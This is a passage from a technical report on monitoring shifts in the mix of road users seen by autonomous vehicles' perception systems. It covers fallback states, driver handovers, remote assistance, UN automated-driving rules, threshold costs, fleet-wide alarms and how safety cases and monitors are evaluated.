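Slowing down can keep the car in the cautious state. Suppose that at 50 km/h it meets 60 parked cars, 25 moving cars and 15 pedestrians each minute. At 30 km/h it passes only 36 parked cars a minute, while the other counts stay about the same. The share of pedestrians rises from 15% to almost 20%, although nothing in the street has changed. Only about 15% of windows would then meet the exit threshold, compared with 79% before. The monitor therefore needs a separate reference mix for the lower speed, and should switch to it as soon as the car slows down.

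Fog causes the opposite error. If it settles over a street with 25% pedestrians, the share of pedestrian labels drops from 24.0% to 16.5%, as in the earlier example, and 58% of windows meet the threshold for leaving the cautious state. The car would then speed up just as its detector started to miss people. A low share of pedestrian labels should end the cautious state only if the image features are also normal.

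The full logic might look like this:

| State (illustrative) | Enter when | Leave when | Who may clear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious: 30 km/h, wider gaps | 64 or more pedestrian labels, or unusual image features | 47 or fewer labels, normal features and ten minutes in the state | The car's software |
| Restricted: avoids the district | Caution lasts 30 minutes, or several cars agree | A labelled sample shows acceptable errors | A safety engineer |
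| Stopping | Lidar or radar repeatedly finds people whom the camera misses, or no permitted route is left | Someone has found and removed the cause | Trained staff, never a passenger |

The car should move to a stricter state at once and return one state at a time. Software can safely end a mild response because a mistake does little harm and the monitor keeps running. After a stop, the software that decides whether to drive on may depend on the same perception that failed, so a person should make that decision.

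Proposals at the UN take a similar approach. A British paper on remote support from October 2026 describes "remote termination" as switching off automated driving features until someone rescinds the order, according to a summary on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that collects the papers of the UN's vehicle working groups.

### Handing over to a driver

If the car has a driver, the automated system can ask them to take over, but drivers don't respond instantly. In *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (2019), Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues pooled 129 studies and found an average take-over time of about 2.7 seconds. Many of those studies put drivers in urgent situations, where people react faster.

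*Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, measured how long 26 drivers in a simulator took to resume control when they had no reason to hurry. The median was about 4.6 seconds for drivers who were watching the road and 6.1 seconds for those who were reading. The slowest took almost 26 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h covers about 360 metres. A system that allowed only the median time would give half of drivers too little time.

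Drivers also need time to regain steady control after taking the wheel. Natasha Merat and colleagues (2014) found in *Transition to Manual* that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after automated driving. If the car hands over among a crowd of pedestrians, the driver faces the hardest part of the trip during those seconds. After a class-mix alarm, it makes more sense for the car to slow down first and ask the driver to take over on a quieter stretch.

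UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, sets out such a transition. The system asks the driver to take over and keeps driving in the meantime. It must make the request more insistent within four seconds. If the driver doesn't respond, it begins a minimum risk manoeuvre no sooner than ten seconds after the request, though it may begin immediately if there is a severe fault. The manoeuvre stops the car with its hazard lights on, and the system should aim to brake no harder than 4 m/s². The driver can't switch the automation back on until the next engine start.

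| | 60 km/h | 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Distance in the 10-second transition | 167 m | 361 m |
| Braking distance at 4 m/s² | 35 m | 163 m |
| Total | 201 m | 524 m |

For events that can be planned for, such as a motorway exit, the regulation requires the system to request a handover early enough for the car to stop before the event if nobody responds. At 130 km/h, the request must come more than half a kilometre before the event. A class-mix alarm leaves time for a planned handover unless the pedestrians are already on the carriageway. The regulation applies to roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, so any pedestrian there is a reason to slow down immediately, without waiting for a test.

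What counts as a successful handover is still disputed. In autumn 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed changes to the newer UN rules, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises. Under the proposal, the system would give up control gradually as the driver takes over, and could take it back if the car started to move unsafely. The driver would have to be physically positioned to use the controls and have shown a suitable response, and merely touching the wheel would not be enough. Films and other activities that the car allows only during automated driving would stop when the handover begins. If the driver isn't ready in time, the car would end the handover and stop safely.

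They also propose that the system may give an advance notice that doesn't yet start the handover. That would suit a class-mix monitor well. The car could tell the driver to be ready when the monitor's running sum is halfway to the threshold, and a false alarm at that point would only give the driver an unnecessary message.

### Getting help for a car without a driver

A driverless car has nobody on board to take over, and remote assistance doesn't fill that role. The British paper separates remote assistance, in which a person provides information while the system goes on driving, from remote driving, in which the person drives. A remote assistant can tell the car whether a blocked lane is passable or whether the street ahead really is full of people, but can't prevent a collision if the detector misses someone two seconds beforehand.

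After a class-mix alarm, an assistant could check the detector directly, using the previous section's test on about 20 pedestrians. By watching the camera image with the detector's boxes drawn on it, the assistant could find 20 pedestrians on a busy street in a minute or two, instead of the hours or days that annotators need. But the assistant would have only the camera image to go on, so fog could hide the same people from both the assistant and the detector.

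Remote assistance fails when many cars need it at once. In December 2025, a large power cut in San Francisco left many traffic lights dark. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but some also sent requests for a person to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day. Still, the requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion.

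A small calculation shows how suddenly this can happen. Suppose that a fleet of 500 cars has five assistants, each of whom needs 20 seconds per request. Together they can answer 900 an hour. If each car asks once an hour, there are 500 requests, and few cars wait long. If a blackout makes each car ask four times an hour, there are 2,000, and the queue grows by 1,100 an hour. After half an hour, 550 cars' requests would be waiting if every car could have several open, and a new one would wait about 37 minutes. (In practice a stopped car asks once and then blocks the road, so the queue is shorter and the streets are fuller.)

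When a sports match ends, every car nearby meets the same crowd, so their class-mix monitors can all raise alarms at once. The cars should report these alarms together so that one person can decide for the whole district. Each car also needs a safe default for when no answer comes, such as continuing slowly along a route it has already confirmed. The British paper suggests that the UN might develop requirements for cases where expected remote support doesn't arrive.

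### Stopping safely

Definitions of the minimal risk condition have changed. According to BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2020), an entry in a British glossary of automated driving terms, the first version required the likelihood of a collision to be as low as possible. Five months later, the second version required a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash, and gave leaving the operational design domain as an example of a reason to stop.

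An international standard (ISO, 2024) divides the fallback manoeuvre into two basic types, stopping in the traffic lane and stopping on the shoulder. It sets rules for choosing between them and for switching from one to the other. It doesn't cover how a system should detect that it needs to stop, so manufacturers remain responsible for linking a monitor to the manoeuvre.

Stopping in the lane requires little from perception, but other drivers may hit the car from behind. Stopping on the shoulder gets the car out of their way, but it first has to find a free space and cross the area in between, where there may be cyclists and pedestrians. If the alarm concerns the detection of those people, pulling over relies on the component in doubt.

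A fallback can itself cause harm, as it did in the Cruise accident in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked, hit her and stopped. Instead of staying where it was, the Cruise car then tried to pull over while she was still underneath and dragged her about six metres. Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise commissioned to investigate, found that the software had mistaken the impact for a side collision.

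The software applied its rule for reaching a safer place after misreading the situation. A designer can guard against this by ranking manoeuvres according to how much the car must know about its surroundings to perform them safely. When the map and lidar are reliable and only the class labels are in doubt, the car can pull over slowly, treating every object as a possible person. After any contact, or when several sensors disagree, it should brake to a standstill and stay there until a person has checked around and under it.

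### Keeping an escape plan ready at every step

A car can't always find a safe way to stop after the alarm has sounded. Rohan Sinha, Edward Schmerling and Marco Pavone therefore make the planner prepare one in advance, as they describe in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*. Their method, Fallback-Safe MPC, uses model predictive control (MPC), in which a controller plans a short way ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again.

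Let x be the vehicle's true state, such as its position and speed, and x̂ the perception system's estimate. Engineers choose a set E of tolerable errors, for example up to 1.3 metres sideways. Perception counts as reliable while x − x̂ lies in E, and as faulty otherwise. They also define a recovery set of states in which the vehicle can remain safe without the perception system. These might include a drone standing in an empty field or a car standing still in a suitable place.

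At every step, the planner computes a normal plan and a recovery plan under three conditions:

1. The recovery plan keeps the vehicle within its safety limits for every error in E and every disturbance, such as wind, up to a known size.
2. It ends in the recovery set within a fixed number of steps, using only measurements that remain reliable when perception fails.
3. Both plans begin with the same control input.

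The normal and recovery plans share their first input, so the vehicle carries out the first step of both at once. If the alarm comes at the next step, the vehicle continues with the recovery plan it already has instead of computing a new one, because the new estimate of its position may be wrong. If the planner can't find a recovery plan that would still work after a normal move, it has to choose a different move. A car that recovers by braking must therefore drive slowly enough to stop within the space it has already found to be clear.

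The alarm comes from an anomaly score, which can be any number that tends to rise as perception gets worse. To set the threshold, the engineers run trial drives in which they know the true state and record the score at the first fault of each drive. With 99 recorded faults and δ = 9%, for example, the monitor raises an alarm whenever the current score is above at least nine of the 99 recorded ones. The chance that it misses a fault then satisfies

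P(miss) ≤ δ + 1/(number of recorded faults + 1) + TV.

TV is the total variation distance between the circumstances of the faults in the trials and those on the real trip. If the circumstances are the same, TV is zero and the bound in this example is 9% + 1% = 10%. The bound holds however well the score works, because a poor score leads to more false alarms instead of more missed faults. But it does require examples of failure. With fewer than 100 recorded faults, the monitor can meet a limit of 1% only by raising an alarm all the time.

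Label shift weakens this guarantee. Suppose the faults are the wrong labels in the running example. At the reference mix, pedestrians account for 15 of the 32 errors per 1,000 tracks, or 47%. When pedestrians make up 25% of tracks, they account for 25 of 40 errors, or 62.5%. If pedestrian faults and car faults each look the same as before, TV is about 0.16, and the bound on the miss rate rises from 10% to about 26%. The actual miss rate may be much lower, but the trials no longer prove it. A class-mix alarm therefore also warns that the calibration of other monitors may be out of date.

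Both tests were simulated. In the first, a drone's camera failed during landing. A drone that always kept a recovery plan ready broke off the landing and flew away, while one whose planner assumed working perception crashed. In the second, a drone had to cross a busy road on which it must not land. The drone that kept a recovery plan ready slowed down on the near side until it had a plan that reached safe ground on the far side. Another drone, which looked for a recovery plan only after the fault, had to come down on the road. The monitor was perfect in both tests, so they tested only the planner.

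The third test used a realistic flight simulator in which an aircraft used a camera to steer along a runway. Sinha and colleagues trained the aircraft's network on 40,000 images from clear mornings, then added rain, snow and darkness. They used 100 runs to set the monitor's threshold and 900 to test it. The share of missed faults stayed within the limit at every setting, and false alarms were close to zero even when the limit was 5%. With a 10% limit, the aircraft never left the runway. More than 80% of the runs that the monitor interrupted would otherwise have left the runway, so up to a fifth of the stops were unnecessary.

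These results are encouraging for sudden faults in an almost empty environment. A runway has no pedestrians, and braking to a stop there doesn't risk a rear-end collision. The method also doesn't allow a return to normal driving after an alarm, which would be impractical for a taxi that may meet several crowds in a day.

A class-mix alarm could still be useful to such a planner if it changed E instead of triggering the recovery plan. Sinha and colleagues explain that a larger E makes normal driving more cautious and the fallback less frequent. In the cautious state, a car could assume that any upright object near the kerb might be a person who may step out. It would then slow down wherever it couldn't stop for one, and keep its speed where the pavement was empty or behind a fence. This would be better than a flat limit of 30 km/h, though it needs a planner that can take such errors as an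 input.

### What the new UN rules require

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations approved two closely related sets of rules for automated driving systems. Regulation 185 is for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals, and Global Technical Regulation 26 also covers countries such as the United States that use other systems. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that they would enter into force in roughly a month. For Regulation 185 this was too early. In a notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) still called it a draft, which will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object. It can therefore take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. The global regulation has no direct force, because, as NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical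 Regulation* (2026) explains, each country has to bring it into its own rules. (NHTSA is the US road safety agency.)

The draft global regulation sets broad requirements. According to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", and the system must detect and respond to objects and events that matter to its driving. Sidley notes that the draft contains no quantitative performance requirements and prescribes no particular technology. Manufacturers therefore don't have to monitor the class mix, and the rules set no error limit or false-alarm rate for those that do. According to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the rules depend less on pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case (a documented argument that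 the system is safe) and monitoring in service.

The rules specify when the car must fall back to a mitigated risk condition, their term for a minimal risk condition, but not how it gets there. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises draft guidance under which the car should end up fully stopped with the parking brake on, possibly with its hazard lights on. It may stop in its lane or on the shoulder, leave the motorway first, or drive to the nearest parking spot. Slowing to 30 km/h is therefore a change in normal driving, not a mitigated risk condition, and the manufacturer has to justify it in the safety case.

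In another British paper from September 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, the reasons for such a stop include collisions, faults, remote termination, leaving the operational design domain and failed handovers, but not a changed class mix. A manufacturer could make a changed mix a reason by writing the accepted band of mixes into the operational design domain, so that an alarm would mean the car had left that domain. But the car would then have to begin a fallback whenever a crowd leaving a concert pushed the mix outside the band, even on streets where slowing down is enough. It seems wiser to keep the band in the safety case, together with the response to each level of error, and to use the design domain only to exclude mixes in which the car shouldn't drive at all.

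The rules also limit slowing down, because they forbid unreasonable disruption of traffic. A proposed explanation, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, clarifies that normal interactions are allowed even if others have to adapt their speed, such as when a car joins from a slip road. It doesn't specify how long a car may drive at 30 km/h on a 50 km/h street because of a statistical alarm.

The manufacturer has to test the fallback before approval. The draft guidance encourages it to explain which scenarios it chose and why there are enough of them, given the intended use and the operational design domain. For a response to a changed mix of road users, the scenarios should include alarms raised in the middle of a crowd, with a lorry close behind, and while the remote assistants are busy.

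After approval, manufacturers must monitor their vehicles continuously and report their performance, and each vehicle must store safety-relevant data. A proposal in the same collection, from the engineering society SAE, would treat a decline in performance as an unreasonable risk only after an analysis of its frequency and severity. This matches the weighted error of the previous section, and a log of alarms would be of little use for judging risk without that calculation.

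The reporting rules don't fully cover unsafe stops. A car's failure to reach a mitigated risk condition when it needs to is reportable. But SAE points out in *ADS* (2026), a proposal on this rule, that no report is required if the car reaches that condition but stops in an unsafe place, or if conflicts with other road users occur while it is there. A car that stops across a busy pedestrian crossing has therefore met the requirement. A collision may be reportable in its own right, but a company that counts only failed stops and collisions will miss stops that nearly caused a collision. It should record where each car stopped, how long it stood there and who had to go around it.

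The guidance is also unfinished. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), the UN forum may adopt it in March 2027. Work on remote assistance will come after that.

Class-mix alarms might eventually be used in this reporting as a leading indicator, meaning a measurement that worsens before crashes do. The European Commission tested two such indicators on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, as GlobalAutoRegs reports. Distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an area under the curve of 0.883, meaning that a randomly chosen crash would score as riskier than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. Time to collision scored 0.832. To report class-mix alarms in the same way, a manufacturer would have to show that they occur more often before near misses than at other times.

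## Setting the threshold and testing the whole system

One false alarm every few hours may be tolerable in a single car, but not in a fleet. With its threshold at ln(10,000), the running example's CUSUM guarantees an average of at least 10,000 tracks, or 5.6 hours, between false alarms. If 1,000 cars each drive ten hours a day, they could produce about 1,800 false alarms a day. (The fleet, the rates and the costs below are illustrative, like the example itself.)

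### What fewer false alarms cost

Raising the run length to 1.8 million tracks, or 1,000 hours of driving, cuts the fleet's false alarms by a factor of 180, to ten a day. The threshold rises from 9.21 to 14.40, and the average delay rises from about 350 tracks to 546, or from 12 minutes to 18. Each real change therefore takes an average of six minutes longer to detect. In that time the car meets about 600 road users and labels six more pedestrians as cars than it would have at the reference mix.

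These run lengths are guaranteed minimums. At the lower threshold, the actual average is around half a million tracks, which would mean about 36 false alarms a day instead of 1,800. In simulation, a threshold of about 10.4 is enough for an actual average of 1.8 million tracks, with a delay of 13 minutes. But if pedestrians usually make up 17.6% of tracks instead of 15%, the actual average at the lower threshold falls to little more than 10,000, so it is safer to plan with the guaranteed figures.

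Evidence builds up more slowly in a monitor that tests against the accepted band, so reducing its false alarms adds more delay. A tenfold reduction adds about 13 minutes, compared with three for the plain CUSUM.

### How many of the alarms are true

How far anyone can trust an alarm depends on how often the mix really changes. Suppose that each car meets a lasting change to 25% pedestrians once in 100 hours of driving, which makes 100 such changes a day across the fleet. If each lasts an hour, the monitor will detect nearly all of them. Counting repeated alarms about the same change once gives:

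| Average run length in tracks | False alarms a day | Average delay | True alarms, at 100 real changes a day | True alarms, at 10 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,800 | 12 minutes | 5% | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 180 | 15 minutes | 36% | 5% |
| 1.8 million | 10 | 18 minutes | 91% | 50% |
| 18 million | 1 | 21 minutes | 99% | 91% |

At the lowest threshold, 19 out of 20 alarms are false even when real changes are fairly common, so the people checking them will soon stop taking them seriously.

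A true alarm may still be harmless. On a quiet evening with fewer cars, the pedestrian share rises even though there are no more pedestrians. If half of the real changes are of this kind, fewer than half of the alarms indicate more pedestrians, even with a run length of 1.8 million tracks. Checking the number of pedestrians per minute before the car responds removes most of the harmless alarms.

### A threshold for each response

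A needless stop does far more harm than a needless log entry, so the two shouldn't share a threshold. Let A be the average run length in tracks, r the number of real changes per hour of driving, D the cost of each minute of delay and F the cost of one needless response. The monitor gets 1,800 independent tracks an hour, and its delay is ln(A)/0.792 minutes, so

cost per hour = 1,800 F / A + r D ln(A) / 0.792.

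A longer run length shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. The sum is smallest at

A ≈ 1,430 F / (r D).

The costs need a common unit. At 100 road users a minute, each minute of delay means one extra pedestrian labelled as a car, so F/D is the number of such mistakes that would be as bad as one needless response. With one real change per 100 hours:

| Response | A needless one is as bad as | Best run length | Threshold | False alarms a day | Delay |
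|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log and report | 0.1 mislabelled pedestrians | 14,000 | 9.6 | 1,300 | 12 minutes |
| Slow to 30 km/h | 1 | 140,000 | 11.9 | 130 | 15 minutes |
| Ask a remote assistant to check | 5 | 710,000 | 13.5 | 25 | 17 minutes |
| Avoid the district | 10 | 1.4 million | 14.2 | 13 | 18 minutes |
| Stop | 100 | 14 million | 16.5 | 1 | 21 minutes |

One running sum can serve all five responses, since the car only has to act as the sum passes each threshold.

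Engineers have to judge how much harm each kind of error does, and they will get it wrong. Overestimating the harm of a needless slowdown tenfold makes the total harm about 10% higher than it could be, while underestimating it tenfold makes the total about 50% higher. It's therefore better to set the threshold too high than too low.

The formula assumes that every response prevents the same amount of harm, which is least plausible for a stop. After 21 minutes, the car has already driven more than ten kilometres among the extra pedestrians, most recently at 30 km/h, so stopping prevents little further harm. It is better to base the decision to stop on the lidar and radar checks described earlier.

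### When many cars raise an alarm at once

Staffing depends on whether the 100 real changes a day are on 100 separate streets or are one festival that 100 cars drive into. At a run length of 1.8 million tracks, the fleet produces 110 alarms in ten hours, or 11 an hour. If each check takes a remote assistant two minutes, that is 22 minutes of work an hour. If the alarms were independent, more than 22 would arrive in only about one hour in a thousand, and even then one assistant could just about keep up.

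At a festival, all 100 running sums start to climb at about the same time. The delay before an alarm has a standard deviation of roughly seven minutes, so most of the alarms arrive within half an hour of each other. Handling them takes 200 minutes of work, so clearing them in that half hour requires seven assistants instead of one. A team sized for the daily average would be too small, which is the mistake that left Waymo's cars waiting in the San Francisco blackout.

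A faulty software release can affect every car in the fleet at once. Suppose a new version of the detector mislabels 12% of the cars it sees as pedestrians, instead of 2%. The share of pedestrian labels rises to about 24%, just as it would if pedestrians had really reached 25% of road users. All 1,000 cars in the fleet raise an alarm soon after they install the release, and checking all the alarms would take 33 hours of work. A reference mix recorded only on weekdays could cause a smaller wave of alarms every Saturday.

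No company can keep 67 assistants on standby for such a half hour, so software should group alarms by district and software version and assign each group to one person. Releasing new versions in stages also helps. If ten cars in different districts get the new version first, they should produce about 0.1 alarms in their first hour. Three alarms would therefore be strong evidence that the release is at fault, and the other 990 cars could keep the old version.

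### Pooling counts across the fleet

Ten cars that pool their counts from the same district gather the necessary 546 tracks in under two minutes instead of 18, provided that they meet different people. A false alarm from the pooled monitor slows down ten cars instead of one. Making false alarms ten times rarer to compensate requires another 87 tracks, which ten cars collect in 17 seconds. The pooled monitor also warns cars before they enter the district.

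However, pooling hides local changes. If only one of the ten cars is on a street with 25% pedestrians, the pooled share is 16%, and the sum keeps falling back to zero. The sum starts to climb only when the pooled share passes 19.7%, which takes five of the ten cars on such streets. Pooling can hide a dirty lens on one car for the same reason. It also depends on a network connection, which may fail in the same emergency that fills the streets with people.

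A fleet should therefore run both a pooled monitor and a separate monitor for each car. Giving each monitor half of the permitted false alarms doubles its required run length, which adds only 26 tracks to the delay. The pooled monitor can cover events across a district, while each car's own monitor covers single streets and faults in that car.

Counts protect privacy better than images, since a car can report "12 pedestrians, 40 cars" without sending anyone's face. But a series of counts with a vehicle number, times and places also records where the passengers went. The car can leave out its number once the server has checked that the report is genuine. Rare classes need more care, because one wheelchair user in a ten-minute count for a single street may be identifiable. The server could keep such classes only as monthly totals for a whole city, the only form in which they are useful. The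 recordings that annotators need after an alarm intrude on privacy far more, so a company should decide in advance who may watch them and when to delete them.

### Testing before the monitor acts

Engineers can start with recorded drives in which the true classes are known. To imitate label shift, they randomly sample whole scenes, favoring those with many pedestrians, until pedestrians make up 25% of tracks. Pedestrians may also look different in these scenes because people in a crowd hide one another, so the engineers should check that the detector still labels 90% of them correctly. If it doesn't, the test combines label shift with a change in appearance. Engineers can also randomly delete 40 of every 85 car tracks, which produces the same share of pedestrians without adding any. This imitates the quiet evening, when the system should log the change without slowing the car.

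The threshold must be tested on recordings that were not used to set it. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested monitors for a network that finds runways in images. They split their training and validation images by runway rather than at random, because pictures of the same runway are too similar. For a car, the equivalent is to split the recordings by street and by day.

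Simulation can then vary the mix and the appearance separately. The whole system should respond as follows:

| | Usual mix | More pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Clear air | No alarm | Class-mix alarm, and the car slows down |
| Fog | Image-feature alarm, no correction of scores | Image-feature alarm, although the label counts look normal |

A monitor that uses only label counts will usually fail in the lower right cell. Teams can easily leave the upper right cell out of their tests. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* lists the threats that a monitor may face on the road: new classes, changed appearance, unusual attributes or interactions of known objects, deliberate attacks and ordinary errors. The list does not include a changed class mix, so a team that based its test plan on it would never test for one.

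The next step is shadow mode, in which the monitor runs on cars in normal service but its alarms don't affect the driving. This shows how often it raises false alarms in real traffic. By a standard statistical rule, 3,000 hours of ordinary driving without a false alarm give 95% confidence that the true rate is at most one per 1,000 hours. A fleet of 1,000 cars drives that much in a morning, but a single morning includes little variety in weather and events, so the hours should come from many days, including weekends and holidays.

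Missed changes are harder to find because no alarm marks them. If the mix changes once in 100 hours and the monitor misses one change in 20, there is one missed change per 2,000 hours. Annotators who review 300 randomly chosen hours without an alarm will most likely find none. They should look where a change is probable, such as near stadiums on match days, or where the pooled monitor raised an alarm and a car's own monitor didn't.

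Shadow mode can't test the response because the car never slows down. Engineers can't see whether slowing would change the car's counts of parked cars or lead drivers behind it to overtake dangerously. The company therefore has to test the slowdown separately, on a few cars with safety drivers, before it gives the monitor control over the fleet.

### Measuring the car and the monitor together

A monitor can detect errors well and still make the vehicle worse. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose to judge it by its effect on the whole system, with three measures averaged over the test scenarios:

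safety gain = safety with the monitor − safety without it

residual hazard = safety with perfect perception − safety with the monitor

availability cost = progress without the monitor − progress with it.

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard of the system without a monitor. Engineers have to define "safety" and "progress" themselves, and the result depends heavily on their definitions.

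Guerin and colleagues showed this in the driving simulator CARLA. A pedestrian steps out from between parked cars, and an emergency braking system relies on a neural network to detect them. The monitor watches for low contrast and for boxes that suddenly appear, and stops the car at once if it finds either. They ran 53 simulations, most of them with disturbed images, and scored the same monitor in two ways:

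| What counts | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong detections in single frames | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

When scored frame by frame, the monitor caught about three quarters of the errors and seldom intervened without reason. But it prevented only half of the accidents, and it cut driving time by 80%. The first false alarm ended the drive, so even a few among hundreds of frames were enough to cut a drive short.

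The class-mix monitor avoids most of this loss because its usual response is mild. If 130 false alarms a day each make a car drive at 30 km/h instead of 50 for ten minutes, the fleet loses between eight and nine hours out of 10,000. Slowing down for an hour at each of 100 real changes loses more, 40 hours, which is a reason to check whether a change is harmful before slowing for its whole duration.

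Guerin and colleagues also criticise tests that ask only whether a monitor detects altered inputs. These tests count every altered input as dangerous and every normal input as safe, regardless of how the network handles them. A class-mix monitor that raised an alarm on every quiet evening would score perfectly. In their third example, a drone looks for a place to make an emergency landing, and rejecting a good place can be dangerous because there may be no other. A false alarm that makes a car stop in a live lane can also be dangerous, so needless interventions should count against safety as well as availability.

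In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), Salvi, Trapp and Weiss used these measures to evaluate a monitor that links driving conditions to detection errors. The monitor learns rules that predict whether the detector will miss objects in particular conditions, such as a dark city street with low contrast. The rules are fuzzy, meaning that an image can partly belong to a group of conditions. They trained the monitor on 6,127 BDD100K images and tested it on another 2,626, leaving out the 13% whose conditions they had excluded from the operational design domain. They compared it with four other monitors, including one that raised alarms at random. In the table, a hazardous miss is a missed object in the region ahead of the car, and "gain" and "cost" are safety gain and availability cost.

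| Monitor | Any missed object: gain | Cost | Hazardous miss: gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.202 | 0.236 | 0.0015 | 0.431 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.185 | 0.208 | 0.0022 | 0.391 |
| Decision tree | 0.193 | 0.206 | 0.0011 | 0.396 |
| Neural network | 0.033 | 0.050 | 0.0048 | 0.769 |
| Fuzzy rules | 0.0175 | 0.014 | 0.0 | 0.032 |

Salvi and colleagues conclude that their monitor can improve safety without reducing availability. It reduced availability the least, but it also had the lowest safety gain in both comparisons and caught none of the hazardous misses. A monitor that never raised an alarm would also have caught none of them, without reducing availability at all. They attribute the low gain to the design domain, which already excluded the worst conditions. This is plausible for hazardous misses, which affected only about 0.5% of images, but the detector missed something in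 about 41% of images, so the monitor still had many misses to catch.

The comparison is also flawed because its totals are inconsistent. Safety gain and residual hazard should add up to the same total for every monitor, since the detector makes the same errors whichever monitor is used. For missed objects, the totals range from 0.396 to 0.475, so the monitors may not all have been tested on the same images. The random monitor's results are the most useful part of the study because they show that two trained monitors did no better than chance at catching missed objects. Anyone testing a class-mix monitor should include a random one that raises the same number of alarms.

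### What the safety case should contain

Hodge and colleagues stress that a safety case must show that the system will stay safe in service, not just that its developers built it properly. In their safety case, Salvi and colleagues multiplied the miss rate in each group of conditions by how often that group occurs, then added the results. The running example's average error of 3.2% is the same kind of sum, so a safety case that relies on it needs a monitor to detect changes in the mix.

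Their calculation also shows how the choice of unit can distort a safety case. In their scenario, a crash takes fourteen missed frames in a row, but they assume that every missed frame causes one. They multiply a miss rate of 0.23 per frame by a 0.0022 chance that a stopped car is ahead, which gives 0.00051 crashes per frame, or about one every three minutes at ten frames a second. A safety case for a class-mix monitor should count whole encounters with road users rather than individual frames.

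It could make these claims:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The reference mix is right for each context | The number of separate scenes behind it, and their dates |
| Errors within the accepted band are tolerable | Error rates for each class, weighted by harm |
| The car is safe enough before the alarm comes | Driving tests at the new mix without a monitor, for at least half an hour |
| False alarms are as rare as stated | At least 3,000 hours in shadow mode, spread over many days |
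| The response reduces risk | The same scenarios with and without the monitor |
| Assistants can handle the peak | An exercise in which 100 cars raise an alarm together |
| The argument is still valid | A review after every software release and before every new district |

The third claim is the hardest to support, because in about one change in twenty the delay exceeds half an hour.

ISO 21448, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022), deals with hazards that arise when no part of the system has failed, for example because it cannot perceive its surroundings correctly. A detector that makes more mistakes in a crowd fits this description. The standard covers driving automation from level 1 to level 5, and remote assistance where it can lead to hazards. It calls for an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum number of incidents per hour. The 2022 edition added a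 clause on monitoring vehicles in use and resolving the problems found, and a log of class-mix alarms belongs under that clause.

The other is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It extends the older safety standards to AI, with clauses on designing thresholds, collecting field data and periodically re-evaluating the safety argument. It also covers AI used as a safety mechanism. A CUSUM is ordinary statistics, but a neural network that checks image features for fog would need its own safety argument. If a pooled monitor in a data centre uses AI, the document addresses the monitor's effects on the vehicle but not its development.

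Neither document gives the numbers. ISO explains that AI applications vary too widely for detailed requirements, so it concentrates on principles for building an argument. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) also says that ISO/PAS 8800 sets objectives but leaves open how to verify and quantify them. It adds that developers must generate synthetic edge cases to find gaps in their data and models. These would naturally include simulated changes in the mix of road users. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already broken down the acceptable risk of the whole vehicle into error rates for its AI components, which it argues isn't the case for level 3 systems (those that drive themselves but may ask a driver to take over). A company therefore has to derive and justify its own limit, such as 20 pedestrians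 labelled as cars per 1,000 tracks.

According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), ISO/PAS 8800 recommends deriving new requirements partly from weaknesses found in operation. For example, if the cars keep raising alarms outside schools, the company could require a separate reference mix and a lower error rate for children there.

### Evidence from the road

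The published tests don't show whether any developer runs a class-mix monitor on public roads. Guerin and colleagues tested their car in a simulator, Salvi and colleagues used recorded images, and Dario and colleagues used synthetic views of runways, and none of them monitored the class mix. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* cites companies' disengagement reports, which record when automated driving had to end, but it uses them as evidence that weather and lighting affect perception. A regulator or buyer checking a particular fleet would have to ask the developer for its shadow-mode records, including how many hours the cars drove and what share of the alarms annotators confirmed.
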